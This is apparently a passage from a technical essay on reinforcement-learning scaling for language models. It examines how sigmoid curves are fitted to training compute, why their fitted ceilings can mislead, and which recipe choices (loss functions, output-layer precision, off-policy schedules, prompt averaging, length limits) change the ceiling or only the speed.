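Tuning the learning rate removes only part of the problem. Smaller updates can offset the greater fragility only if the best fine-tuning rate falls quickly as pretraining gets longer. When Springer and colleagues tuned the rate for the fine-tuning task, performance on that task still eventually declined with longer pretraining on two of six datasets, and performance on general text declined on four. A rate lower than the best one protected general ability for longer but reduced performance on the new task. The apparent limit on useful pretraining therefore depends on the fine-tuning rate and on whether that rate is chosen for the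 new task or for general ability.

The finding may not extend to larger models or other data. In the same fine-tuning setups, Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. They leave open whether it would appear with more pretraining. A higher fine-tuning learning rate would probably make it appear sooner.

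## Fitting a curve to reinforcement-learning compute

The fine-tuning laws for model size are fitted to the final losses of several finished runs. Reinforcement learning of a large model usually takes too much compute for that, so many of its curves come from a single run. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* describes the fit as a regression that predicts the last stretch of a run from its earlier scores, for one starting model. The best-known curve for this is the sigmoid of Khatri and colleagues. Reports that a setting raised the ceiling are often based on a parameter of this fit, and the run itself may have stopped well below that ceiling.

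### The sigmoid and its limit

The curve is

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

where R is the pass rate after compute C, $R_0$ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling. The total gain is $A-R_0$, and the share of it that a run has made so far is

$$q=\frac{1}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

At the midpoint $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ this share is one half, whatever the value of B. The steepness B determines how fast the share changes on either side. For B = 1.70, the value in the longest run that Khatri and colleagues report, it grows like this:

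| Compute, as a multiple of the midpoint | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 98% |

The curve is a symmetrical S when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Doubling compute from the midpoint adds 26% of the total gain, and a further fivefold increase adds only 22%.

Far above the midpoint, the sigmoid turns into a power law. Write $x=(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B$. When C is much larger than $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, x is small and $1/(1+x)$ is close to $1-x$, so

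$$R(C)\approx A-\frac{D}{C^{B}},\qquad D=(A-R_0)\,C_{\mathrm{mid}}^{B}$$

The approximation has the same form as the pretraining law for loss, with B as the exponent, except that it rises toward a ceiling instead of falling toward a floor. At five times the midpoint, it puts the share of the gain at 93.5%, close to the exact figure of 93.9%. It is less accurate at lower compute, giving 69% instead of 76% at twice the midpoint and zero instead of 50% at the midpoint.

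### From test scores to a fitted ceiling

Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 random problems from their training collection. At each test the model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and R is the pass rate over those 16,000 answers. Sampling gives R a standard error of at most 0.4 percentage points. Because the test problems come from the same collection as the training problems, A is a ceiling for problems of that kind and may not apply to other benchmarks.

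The fit excludes the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems. During that pass, the reward rises quickly, almost in proportion to compute, and only later follows the sigmoid. In less stable recipes, early scores also tend to stall or fluctuate.

Fitting A, B and $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ all at once proved difficult, so they search a grid of 71 values of A, from 0.450 to 0.800, and 100 values of $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, from 100 to 40,000 GPU-hours. For each pair they find the best B, and they keep the combination with the smallest squared error. Because the grid has no values of A above 0.800, even a run that contains no information about its ceiling will produce a believable estimate, and the only warning is a result at the edge of the grid.

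To find the error margin, they ran the same training recipe three times. The fitted ceiling, A, varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise. Three runs give only a rough estimate, and a less stable recipe could well have a wider margin.

B has no margin of its own, since the best B depends on which A goes with it. Rearranging the sigmoid makes this visible:

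$$\frac{R-R_0}{A-R}=\left(\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{mid}}}\right)^{B}$$

The logarithm of the left side is linear in the logarithm of compute, with slope B. Changing A changes the left side, especially near the top of the curve, where $A-R$ is small, and so changes the slope. When two recipes have ceilings within 0.02 of each other, Khatri and colleagues therefore set both ceilings to their average and refit the curves before comparing B.

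### Why the power law overshot

The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its pass rate flattened out near 0.65. Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid and a power law to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the power law gave 1.0. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74 while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to late scores, for example from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

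The shape of the sigmoid explains this pattern. The run's fitted midpoint is 10,909 GPU-hours, so the wide window runs from 0.14 to 4.6 times the midpoint. On a sigmoid, each doubling of compute brings a larger gain than the last until the midpoint, and a smaller one afterwards. Under a power law with a ceiling, the gains shrink with each doubling from the start. To follow the data through the middle of the sigmoid, the power law needs a small exponent, which makes its curve flatten very late.

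A three-point calculation illustrates the size of the error. A power law through points at 0.5, 1.5 and 4.5 times the midpoint of the sigmoid with B = 1.70 has an exponent of 0.45 and levels off at 134% of the true gain. A power law through three points between 2.75 and 5.5 times the midpoint, the window from 30,000 to 60,000 hours, levels off at 101%.

So the power law fails here mainly because the fit starts too early. Other work still uses it. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that performance follows a power law in training resources across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It also reports saturation, but by this it means that learning efficiency levels off as models get larger, which differs from the performance ceiling of a single run.

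The sigmoid successfully forecast the second half of the 100,000-hour run, but little of the gain was left to predict. According to the fitted curve, the run had made 93% of its gain to the plateau by 50,000 hours, where the fit stopped, and 98% by the end. The whole gain can't be more than 0.645, so the predicted rise over the second half was at most about three percentage points. The other long extrapolation, on a larger mixture-of-experts model called Llama-4 Scout, went from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, or from 90% to 98% of the fitted gain. These tests support the claim that the sigmoid can predict where a stable run will plateau once most of the gain has been made, but they provide little evidence about forecasts made midway through the rise.

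Refitting the curve on other windows changed the parameters only slightly. Including the first 1,500 hours left A at 0.645. Using all the scores up to 100,000 hours gave A = 0.655 and B = 1.56, which means a slightly higher ceiling and a slightly more gradual approach to it.

### What an early run can't determine

Early in a run, well below the midpoint, the 1 in the sigmoid's denominator hardly matters and the curve reduces to

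$$R(C)\approx R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{C_{\mathrm{mid}}^{B}}\,C^{B}$$

The ceiling and the midpoint appear only together, in the fraction, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint can produce the same scores as a low ceiling with an early one. No amount of data from this stretch can separate the two values.

Around the midpoint, the sigmoid is nearly straight against the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C)\approx R_0+(A-R_0)\left[\frac12+\frac{B}{4}\ln\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{mid}}}\right]$$

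A straight line gives only two numbers, its height and slope, which can't determine three unknowns. The missing information has to come from the bend above the midpoint.

The following numbers are invented, but each column follows an exact sigmoid that starts from a pass rate of 0.30. The left column's curve has its midpoint at 4,000 GPU-hours and B = 1.70, and the right column's has its midpoint at about 6,300 GPU-hours and B = 1.51.

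| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.60 | Ceiling 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| 2,000 | 0.371 | 0.367 |
| 4,000 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 8,000 | 0.529 | 0.565 |
| 16,000 | 0.574 | 0.661 |
| 40,000 | 0.594 | 0.724 |

Between 1,000 and 4,000 hours, the two curves differ by less than half a percentage point, which is about the noise in a single test of 16,000 answers. More tests would average out some of that noise but wouldn't remove the variation between repeated runs. A team that stopped at 4,000 hours could therefore report either ceiling with an excellent fit.

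### The straight line as a rival

Some researchers avoid the problem by not estimating a ceiling. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Most of their runs covered only the part of the curve before the plateau, so they fitted a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the pass rate. They estimated ceilings only for the ten runs of a 20-million-parameter model, the smallest they trained this way. They say that estimating ceilings for the larger models would have required roughly ten times as much compute per run.

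A log-linear law must fail eventually, because a pass rate can't exceed 1, and Shen and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence of unlimited improvement. Its slope also depends on which part of the S-curve the run covers. On the easier puzzles, their stronger models were already near the plateau, so the fitted slopes were small.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two laws directly. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the scores up to step 200 on five benchmarks, three in mathematics, one in coding (LiveCodeBench) and one in planning. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

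Up to step 200, the straight line and the sigmoid often fit almost equally well. Both had an R² above 0.99 on average scores, meaning they accounted for over 99% of the variation, although single benchmarks were noisier, with values from about 0.85 to 0.99. The quality of these fits would not have distinguished the two runs, but after step 200 the better law depended on the training data. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run with coding problems flattened, so the sigmoid predicted its average and most of its benchmarks better, while the straight line's predictions were increasingly too high.

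Predictions were also more accurate on the mathematics benchmarks than on coding and planning. These benchmarks are a harder test than the one Khatri and colleagues used, because the problems don't come from the training dataset.

The fitted ceilings show which runs had too little information to determine the curve. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the mathematics-only run has a fitted ceiling of exactly 1, the highest value the fit allowed, and a midpoint near the end of the fitted range. On LiveCodeBench, the same run has a ceiling of 1 and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, so neither ceiling describes the model's actual performance.

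A less obvious failure is that the fitted ceiling can depend on the unit of compute. For the run with coding problems, the LiveCodeBench ceiling is 0.485 when the horizontal axis is GPU-hours and 0.380 when it is training steps, even though the scores are the same in both fits. GPU-hours per step grow during the run as the answers get longer, and this slight stretching of the axis moves the ceiling by more than ten points. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the same change moves that run's ceiling only from 0.466 to 0.458. There, the fitted midpoint came early, so the data included the curve's bend.

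Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of why both laws fit. In their simplified model, reinforcement learning on a single prompt makes valid strategies more probable, and the test score depends on how probable they are. While that probability climbs from a to b, a sigmoid and a straight line can each fit the score with an error that shrinks in proportion to $(b-a)^2$. Neither law always fits better. In one of their examples, where the probability climbs from 0.65 to 0.95, the error is at most 4.9 percentage points for the sigmoid and 1.75 for the line. The theory therefore justifies both curves as descriptions of a limited stretch of training, but even within it, the sigmoid's best-fitting ceiling, A, need not equal the score that training finally approaches.

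### Steepness and speed

Khatri and colleagues often use B as their measure of efficiency. Cheng and colleagues point out that B alone doesn't give the rate of improvement, which is

$$\frac{dR}{d\ln C}=(A-R_0)\,B\,q\,(1-q)$$

The rate depends on B, the total gain, and the fraction $q$ of that gain the run has already made. It peaks at the midpoint, where $q(1-q)$ is 0.25. When a run has made 94% of its gain, $q(1-q)$ is below 0.06, so even a recipe with a high B may be improving very slowly.

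On AIME 2025, straight-line fits show the run with coding problems gaining 4.7 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, compared with 3.8 for the run on mathematics alone. The mathematics run looks much faster when judged by B, which was 1.71 for that run and 0.96 for the run with coding problems. However, the fitted total gain was nearly twice as large for the run with coding problems.

The midpoint matters too. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and coding together and fitted a curve to each subject. The mathematics curve has B = 2.05 and a midpoint of 2,896 GPU-hours, and the coding curve has B = 1.09 and a midpoint of 1,675 GPU-hours. At 2,000 GPU-hours, the model has made 32% of its gain in mathematics and 55% of its gain in coding. At 10,000 GPU-hours, the figures are 93% for mathematics and 88% for coding.

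A fairer measure of efficiency is the compute a recipe needs to reach a fixed share of its own gain. Solving the sigmoid for C gives

$$C_q=C_{\mathrm{mid}}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/B}$$

so 90% of the gain takes $C_{\mathrm{mid}}\times 9^{1/B}$. That is about 8,500 GPU-hours for mathematics and 12,600 for coding. The measure still depends on A, because a fit that puts the ceiling too high also puts the 90% mark too late. Comparing recipes by the compute they need to reach the same pass rate avoids this, at least for pass rates that both have actually reached.

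### Refitting with less data

A simple way to test a fitted ceiling is to refit the curve without some of the scores and see whether the ceiling changes. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* for a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check them. One copy of the model invents practice problems, another tries to solve them along with 3,323 target problems, and a third grades the practice problems for relevance and clarity. They fitted the same sigmoid to the share of target problems solved at least once so far, and measured compute by the number of attempts.

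Removing the last 30% of the data lowered the fitted ceiling by 1.6%. Fitting the curve to each of 100 random halves of the data gave ceilings with a standard deviation of 1.1%, and the researchers advise caution about any difference smaller than that.

Removing the end of the run is a much harder test than removing a random half of the scores. The share of problems solved so far can never fall, so neighbouring scores are almost identical, and a random half of them traces nearly the same curve as the full set. Neither test measures the variation between separate runs, which Khatri and colleagues measured with three repeats.

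The difference matters for the comparison between the full method, which has a fitted ceiling of 67.1%, and a version without the grader, which has one of 65.5%. This 1.6-point gap is larger than 1.1 points, but no larger than the shift from dropping the last 30% of the data. The better evidence for the grader is that the full method was ahead at every point in training.

Their measure permanently counts a problem as solved after one success, so even a model that had stopped learning would occasionally solve a new one by luck and raise its score. The curve's true limit is therefore probably above the fitted one. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the true limit, and they treat the fit as a supplement to long runs.

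### What a run must contain

A fitted ceiling is the last observed score plus an extrapolated remainder. With B = 1.70, the remainder is 24% of the total gain for a run that stops at twice its midpoint and 6% for one that stops at five times. If the total gain is 0.30 and the fit misestimates the remainder by half, the ceiling is off by 0.035 at twice the midpoint and by 0.009 at five times. The error drops below the 0.02 margin at about three times the midpoint, which is a reasonable minimum run length if the ceiling is to count as measured.

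The midpoint also comes from the fit, though, so a wrong ceiling can make a run look more complete than it is. In the mathematics-only run of Cheng and colleagues, later scores generally stayed closer to the straight line than to the sigmoid, even though the AIME 2024 fit put the midpoint about a fifth of the way through the fitted range, which easily satisfies the rule above.

Other requirements don't depend on the fitted midpoint. The measured scores should level off, so that each new doubling of compute adds clearly less than the best doubling did. On a sigmoid with B = 1.70, the best doubling adds 29% of the total gain, and the doubling that ends at five times the midpoint adds 11%. The fitted ceiling should stay within its margin when the fit leaves out the last third of the run, and when the horizontal axis is steps instead of GPU-hours. It should not be at or near any limit that the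 fitting procedure imposes. At least one repeat run should be used to measure how far chance alone can move the ceiling.

Many comparisons between recipes are based on less than this. Khatri and colleagues made their first round of comparisons at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and trained only the stable variants for longer. Their finished recipe has a midpoint of 2,542 hours and B = 1.92, so a run with those values would have made 65 to 70% of its gain by the time of those comparisons. Their starting recipe, which resembled GRPO, became unstable after about 3,500 hours, when more than a tenth of its answers exceeded the length limit. A sigmoid can only rise, so it can't represent a breakdown like that. If the curve is fitted to the stable part of such a run, its ceiling is a score that the recipe never reached and may be unable to reach.

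In their conference slides, Khatri and colleagues warn that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling. This is good advice when a long run has measured the ceiling, but if the run stopped near the midpoint of the curve, following it could lead a team to abandon a recipe that was only slow to improve.

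## Which recipe choices change the ceiling and which the speed

Khatri and colleagues tested most of the choices in a reinforcement-learning recipe twice, with different results. In the first round, they changed one thing at a time in a weak starting recipe, and several changes seemed to raise the ceiling a lot. In the second, they combined the best options and undid them one at a time. The ceiling hardly moved, and the variants differed mainly in speed. The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on one model with 8 billion parameters.

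### The starting recipe

Before reinforcement learning, the model went through supervised fine-tuning on about 32 billion tokens of worked solutions. In a typical run, 64 GPUs generated answers and 16 updated the model. Each answer could contain up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 tokens of final solution. The reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The starting recipe was essentially GRPO with separate lower and upper clipping limits.

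The first-round curves are fitted to few scores. A run that ended at 3,500 GPU-hours supplied only about 14 scores for estimating the ceiling, steepness and midpoint. More stable variants ran longer, to about 6,000 GPU-hours with the precision fix and 7,000 with the best loss function, so some comparisons are between ceilings estimated from runs of different lengths.

### Generating answers while training

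Writing the answers takes most of the compute, and some answers take far longer than others. In the simplest schedule, PPO-off-policy-k, the generators write a large batch and then wait while the trainer makes k updates from it. By the last update, the model that wrote the answers is several versions old. This gap between the model that wrote an answer and the model being trained on it is called staleness.

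PipelineRL-k removes the phases. The generators write continuously and load new weights as soon as the trainer has them, even halfway through an answer. The trainer pauses only if it gets k steps ahead. Interconnects reports that this kind of system increases throughput more than fourfold over standard implementations.

In the first round, PipelineRL reached about the same ceiling as PPO-off-policy but had a higher steepness B. Limits of 4 and 8 steps worked equally well, and Khatri and colleagues chose 8.

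Higher throughput alone can't explain the higher B. If a system does the same training in a third of the GPU-hours, every point on the curve moves to a third of its former compute, which divides the midpoint $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ by three and leaves B unchanged. B can rise only if the saving grows during the run, for example because answers get longer and the generators would otherwise wait more, or if each update improves the model more. Khatri and colleagues favour the second explanation, since PipelineRL trains on answers from more recent versions of the model.

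### Loss functions and the clipping limit

The three loss functions in the study differ in how they use the probability ratio ρ, which compares the model in training with the model that wrote the answer. GRPO and DAPO compute a ratio for each token. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) sets the upper clipping limit separately from the lower one, so that a recipe can let tokens gain more probability than they lose. GSPO, a method from the developers of the Qwen models, computes one ratio for the whole answer. CISPO, from the company MiniMax, goes back to one ratio per token but uses it only as a weight:

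$$\text{gradient from one token}=\min(\rho,\ \varepsilon_{\max})\;z\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

Here z is the answer's advantage, and the optimiser treats the weight as a constant.

| Loss | One ratio per | When the ratio passes the upper limit in a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | token | the token drops out of the update |
| GSPO | answer | the whole answer drops out |
| CISPO | token | the token stays, with its weight capped |

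Suppose a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.02 when the generator wrote it and has 0.04 now, a ratio of 2. That is above DAPO's upper limit of 1.26, so the token adds nothing to the update, but it is below CISPO's cap of 4, so CISPO gives the token a weight of 2 and the update keeps raising its probability.

Both GSPO and CISPO had much higher fitted ceilings than DAPO in the first round. CISPO was slightly better than GSPO late in training, but its reward rose almost linearly for a long stretch, which makes its fitted ceiling uncertain. Stability is a better reason to prefer CISPO, because several GSPO runs suddenly diverged. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter model but not Llama-4 Scout, the larger mixture-of-experts model.

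DAPO was also very sensitive to its upper limit, $1+\varepsilon_{\max}$. GRPO usually sets $\varepsilon_{\max}$ to 0.2, and the original DAPO recipe used 0.28. As Khatri and colleagues raised $\varepsilon_{\max}$, the fitted ceiling rose and then fell, dropping from 0.530 at 0.26 to 0.480 at 0.27. They conclude that this setting changes the ceiling, unlike many hyperparameters that change only the speed of convergence. CISPO did about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO needed a limit on the order of a few thousandths, but small changes around that value made little difference.

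A drop of five points between 0.26 and 0.27 is suspicious. Moving the upper limit from 1.26 to 1.27 affects only tokens with ratios of 1.26 or more, and it's hard to see how those tokens could lower the ceiling so much. The drop is bigger than the 0.02 margin, but the DAPO recipe was close to breaking down and even the run at 0.26 lasted only about 5,000 GPU-hours, so two repeats of one setting could well have differed by this much.

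### Precision in the output layer

The generators and the trainer run different software, which rounds intermediate results in different places. As a result, they give slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical weights, which makes ρ differ from 1.

The errors are worst in the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into one score, or logit, for each possible token. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. The usual 16-bit format, BF16, represents numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so rounding can shift a logit of about 20 by up to 0.0625. A shift that large changes the token's probability by about 6%, which is a lot when the clipping limits are only 20 to 30% from 1. In the 32-bit format, FP32, the steps are about 0.000002.

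Using FP32 in the output layer of both systems raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This was the clearest gain with published numbers in the first round. Khatri and colleagues cite it as an example of raising the ceiling without also improving efficiency.

Numerical precision can also determine whether accuracy collapses during training. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) trained four Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the default 16-bit set-up, accuracy rose and then collapsed on all four. None collapsed when the trainer kept more digits in its intermediate results for one small part of the calculation, the part that encodes each token's position. This change added at most about 2% to the time for training computations.

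That change removed only a little of the mismatch. On three models with fixed weights, it lowered the estimated divergence between the generator and the trainer by 22%, 9% and 3%. Ke and colleagues also found that training was stable when both systems used compiled code or when neither did, and collapsed when only one did. So a small numerical difference can separate a stable run from a failed one, and the size of the mismatch is a poor predictor of whether a run will fail.

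*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends replacing BF16 with FP16, which has finer steps but covers a smaller range of numbers. It reports that the switch nearly eliminated the mismatch and made training faster and more stable, with better results. Because all three improved together, it's hard to tell whether the better results reflect a higher ceiling or just a run that didn't break down.

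### Averaging, normalisation and the choice of prompts

The remaining choices determine how much each token and each prompt counts in an update. Suppose the model answers the same prompt twice, correctly in 1,000 tokens and incorrectly in 10,000. The original GRPO gives both answers the same total weight, so each token in the short answer counts ten times as much as one in the long answer, and tokens in long failures are corrected only slightly. Prompt averaging gives every token written for a prompt the same weight and every prompt the same total weight. Token averaging weights all tokens in the batch equally, so prompts with longer answers count more. Of the three, prompt averaging had the highest fitted ceiling.

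Khatri and colleagues found that three ways of normalising advantages performed about equally well: dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing by a standard deviation at all. They chose the batch version, partly on theoretical grounds. GRPO's division gives rare successes extra weight. In a group of 16, a lone success gets an advantage of 3.87, while each of eight successes gets 1. Without the division, the lone success counts about twice as much as one of the eight.

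The starting recipe included prompts in the average even when all their responses got the same reward, although such prompts give no signal. If 16 of 48 prompts are like this, the average gradient is a third smaller than it would be over the other 32. The AdamW optimiser rescales gradients, so a constant reduction would hardly matter, but the share of these prompts changes during a run. Leaving them out gave a higher fitted ceiling. The original version in DAPO also draws new prompts to refill the batch, but Khatri and colleagues skipped this step.

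They also tried permanently retiring a prompt once the model's past pass rate on it had reached 0.9, which again raised the fitted ceiling. But retirement can only help after the first pass through the problems, at about 1,500 GPU-hours, and a 4,000-hour run has time for fewer than two more passes. Retiring prompts saves compute because the model no longer answers problems it has mastered, but it is hard to tell from such a short stretch whether it also raises the final level.

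### Taking choices out of the finished recipe

The finished recipe, ScaleRL, combines PipelineRL with a limit of 8 steps, the CISPO loss, an FP32 output layer, prompt averaging, batch-level normalisation and both kinds of prompt filtering. To limit length, it interrupts the model's reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens with a short message saying that time is up and the model should give its answer.

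In the second round, Khatri and colleagues undid one choice per run and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. In separate runs, they restored the DAPO loss, the 16-bit output layer, PPO-off-policy-8, the original averaging, prompt-level normalisation and the uniform prompts. In another, they replaced interruption with a penalty on long correct answers, which grows from zero at 12,000 tokens to 1 at 14,000. All the fitted ceilings were within the 0.02 margin.

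These ceilings are much closer to measurements than the first round's. With the finished recipe's midpoint and steepness, a run has made about 90% of its gain by 8,000 GPU-hours, where the fitted data ended, and 97% by 16,000. The later scores also followed the extrapolated curves.

Combining the two rounds for loss function and precision gives the following ceilings:

| | 16-bit output layer | FP32 output layer |
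|---|---|---|
| DAPO loss | 0.52 in the starting recipe | 0.61 in the starting recipe, about the same in the finished one |
| CISPO loss | about 0.61 in the finished recipe | 0.61 in the finished recipe |

With only the precision fix added, the starting recipe reaches a fitted ceiling of 0.61, the same as the finished recipe with all its other improvements. If the gains from precision and the loss function added up, the finished recipe's ceiling would be much higher, so either fix alone seems to be enough. This is probably because DAPO discards a token when rounding pushes its ratio past a tight limit, while CISPO only slightly changes the token's weight. An accurate output layer leaves fewer false ratios for DAPO to act on.

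Adding a change to a weak recipe measures how much it helps when no other change has fixed the same problem, while removing it from a good recipe measures how much it still contributes when other changes may have fixed that problem already. The effect of FP32 or CISPO on the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe, so neither comparison gives a single value for it. To find out directly which choices can replace each other, researchers have to vary them together. Testing every combination of seven choices with two options each would take 128 runs, or about two million GPU-hours at this length, but testing only loss function and precision would take four.

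*Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) also criticizes entangled design choices, and it starts from a simpler recipe with one answer per prompt, the plain reward as the training signal and a batch of 32. This makes it easier to attribute a gain to the change that produced it, but the gain may still disappear in a fuller recipe.

The second round did show differences in speed. When Khatri and colleagues fitted all variants with a common ceiling, they found B = 2.01 for the finished recipe and 1.77 with the DAPO loss. If the two had the same midpoint, DAPO would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of its gain. This difference is less certain than the agreement between the ceilings. B for the finished recipe is 1.92 when its ceiling is fitted separately, and B ranged from 1.92 to 2.44 across runs with different numbers of rollouts per prompt, even though the researchers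 call those curves essentially unchanged.

The two rounds also explain some contradictions in Khatri and colleagues' account of their results. Their abstract says that averaging, normalisation, curriculum and the off-policy method mainly affect efficiency. Yet they report that prompt averaging and retiring easy prompts raised the ceiling in the first round, and an appendix says that the choice between PipelineRL and PPO-off-policy is one of the "very few axes" that shift it. The ICLR 2026 conference version keeps the abstract's wording, and the conference slides list the off-policy method and curriculum under training efficiency. For the finished recipe, the long runs support the claim that the off-policy method mainly affects efficiency.

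The slides list CISPO and FP32 under "higher asymptote", which is harder to reconcile with the long runs. The first round found that both raised the ceiling, but undoing either one in the finished recipe did not change it. Khatri and colleagues still recommend keeping both, because a choice that is redundant in one setting can prevent a failure in another. A test on Scout supports keeping FP32, since the finished recipe scaled better with the FP32 output layer than without it.

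### How a failing run lowers its own ceiling

Many first-round comparisons ended just as the starting recipe was becoming unstable. If the instability had already lowered the recipe's scores slightly, it would have lowered the fitted ceiling much more.

In an example with partly invented numbers, a run starts from a pass rate of 0.30 and would follow the finished recipe's curve to 0.61 if it stayed stable. Instability has no effect at 1,500 GPU-hours, but it lowers the pass rate by half a percentage point at about 2,300 and by two percentage points at 3,500.

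| GPU-hours | Healthy run | Failing run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| 2,291 | 0.440 | 0.435 |
| 3,500 | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Ceiling of the sigmoid through these points | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The failing run is still improving, so its scores don't reveal the failure. But its last gain is smaller than it should be, and a sigmoid fitted to those scores mistakes the slowdown for an approaching plateau, which makes the estimated ceiling seven points too low. That error accounts for most of the gap between 0.52 and 0.61. This doesn't prove that the weak recipe would have reached 0.61 if it had stayed stable, but the first-round fits can't rule it out.

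A low fitted ceiling may still be a useful warning. A team that keeps using an unstable recipe will probably never exceed the fitted value, whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the loss function limits what the model can learn, the team needs a different loss, while an unstable run may need only more precise arithmetic or smaller steps.

One warning sign is a high share of answers that hit the length limit. With 768 rollouts per update, runs in which this share reached 10 to 15% usually deteriorated and didn't recover without intervention. In ScaleRL runs, the share stayed below 5% for over 90% of training on the 8-billion-parameter model and never exceeded 2% on Scout.

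### Longer answers

Generation length did change the ceiling in long runs of the finished recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised the limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens per answer:

| Token limit | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Midpoint, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 32,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |

B hardly changed, so almost all of the slowdown comes from the change in the midpoint. Reaching 90% of the gain takes about 8,000 GPU-hours with the shorter limit and 36,000 with the longer one. Part of the increase comes from generating more tokens at every step.

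If both runs start from the same pass rate, between 0.2 and 0.4, the fitted curves cross between about 28,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours. A team with 10,000 GPU-hours would get a better model from the shorter limit, and a test of 4,000 GPU-hours would not show that the longer limit eventually does better. A larger batch was the only other setting in the study that raised the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model by as much.

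The gain of 0.035 is more than the 0.02 margin, but only one run used the longer limit. The model may learn better reasoning from longer answers, or it may just solve more problems because it has more room to work, a gain that would appear whenever the test also uses the longer limit. Testing both trained models at the same limit would separate these two explanations.

### Evidence from other models

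Researchers have fitted the same sigmoid to other models, mostly to study other questions. Shen and colleagues varied pretraining, and Cheng and colleagues varied the training problems. Soon after the study appeared, Interconnects called for reproductions on other data, noting that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn many of the study's mathematics problems from fine-tuning alone. Repeating both rounds in full on another model would be expensive, and the available evidence covers only individual recipe choices.

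*F-GRPO* (2026) compares loss functions from all three generations of method on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. It reports the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. The paper also introduces a focal weighting, which gives less weight to prompts that the model usually solves.

| Loss | AIME 2024, standard | AIME 2024, focal | Instruction following, standard |
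|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.8 | 42.1 | 73.8 |
| DAPO | 39.7 | 38.3 | 72.4 |
| CISPO | 42.6 | 44.2 | 67.1 |

On competition mathematics, the standard versions rank as Khatri and colleagues would predict. But the focal weighting shrinks CISPO's lead over GRPO from 10.8 points to 2.1, much as the precision fix closed the gap for DAPO. On instruction following, a kind of task Khatri and colleagues didn't study, the order reverses. These scores come from selected checkpoints on small test sets, so they can't show what each loss would reach with more training.

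Results on staleness vary in the same way. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with different limits on the age of the answers, and larger limits slowed learning during the first 400 steps. That looks like an effect on speed, as in Khatri's second round. *GAC* (2026) tested the same model at a lag of 16 steps. Other methods designed for stale data ended 4 to 5 points below training on fresh answers, while its own method, which controls how gradients align between updates, scored 53.7% against 53.8% for fresh answers. At a lag of 32 steps, ordinary GRPO collapsed and the new method remained stable. Whether staleness lowers the final score therefore depends on the algorithm, at least over runs of this length.

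Clipping also interacts with staleness. *Stale but Stable* (2026) argues that one fixed clipping range can't suit both fresh and stale tokens, because a range narrow enough to restrain the most outdated tokens also limits learning from the reliable majority. Adapting the range to staleness worked better in its high-lag experiments. This may partly explain why results were so sensitive to DAPO's clipping limit in a recipe that reused each batch for several updates or let the generators fall behind.

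### One learning rate for every recipe

Khatri and colleagues used the same constant learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, and no KL penalty in all these comparisons. That rate may have suited some loss functions better than others, the same weakness that made variants of LoRA look better than they were.

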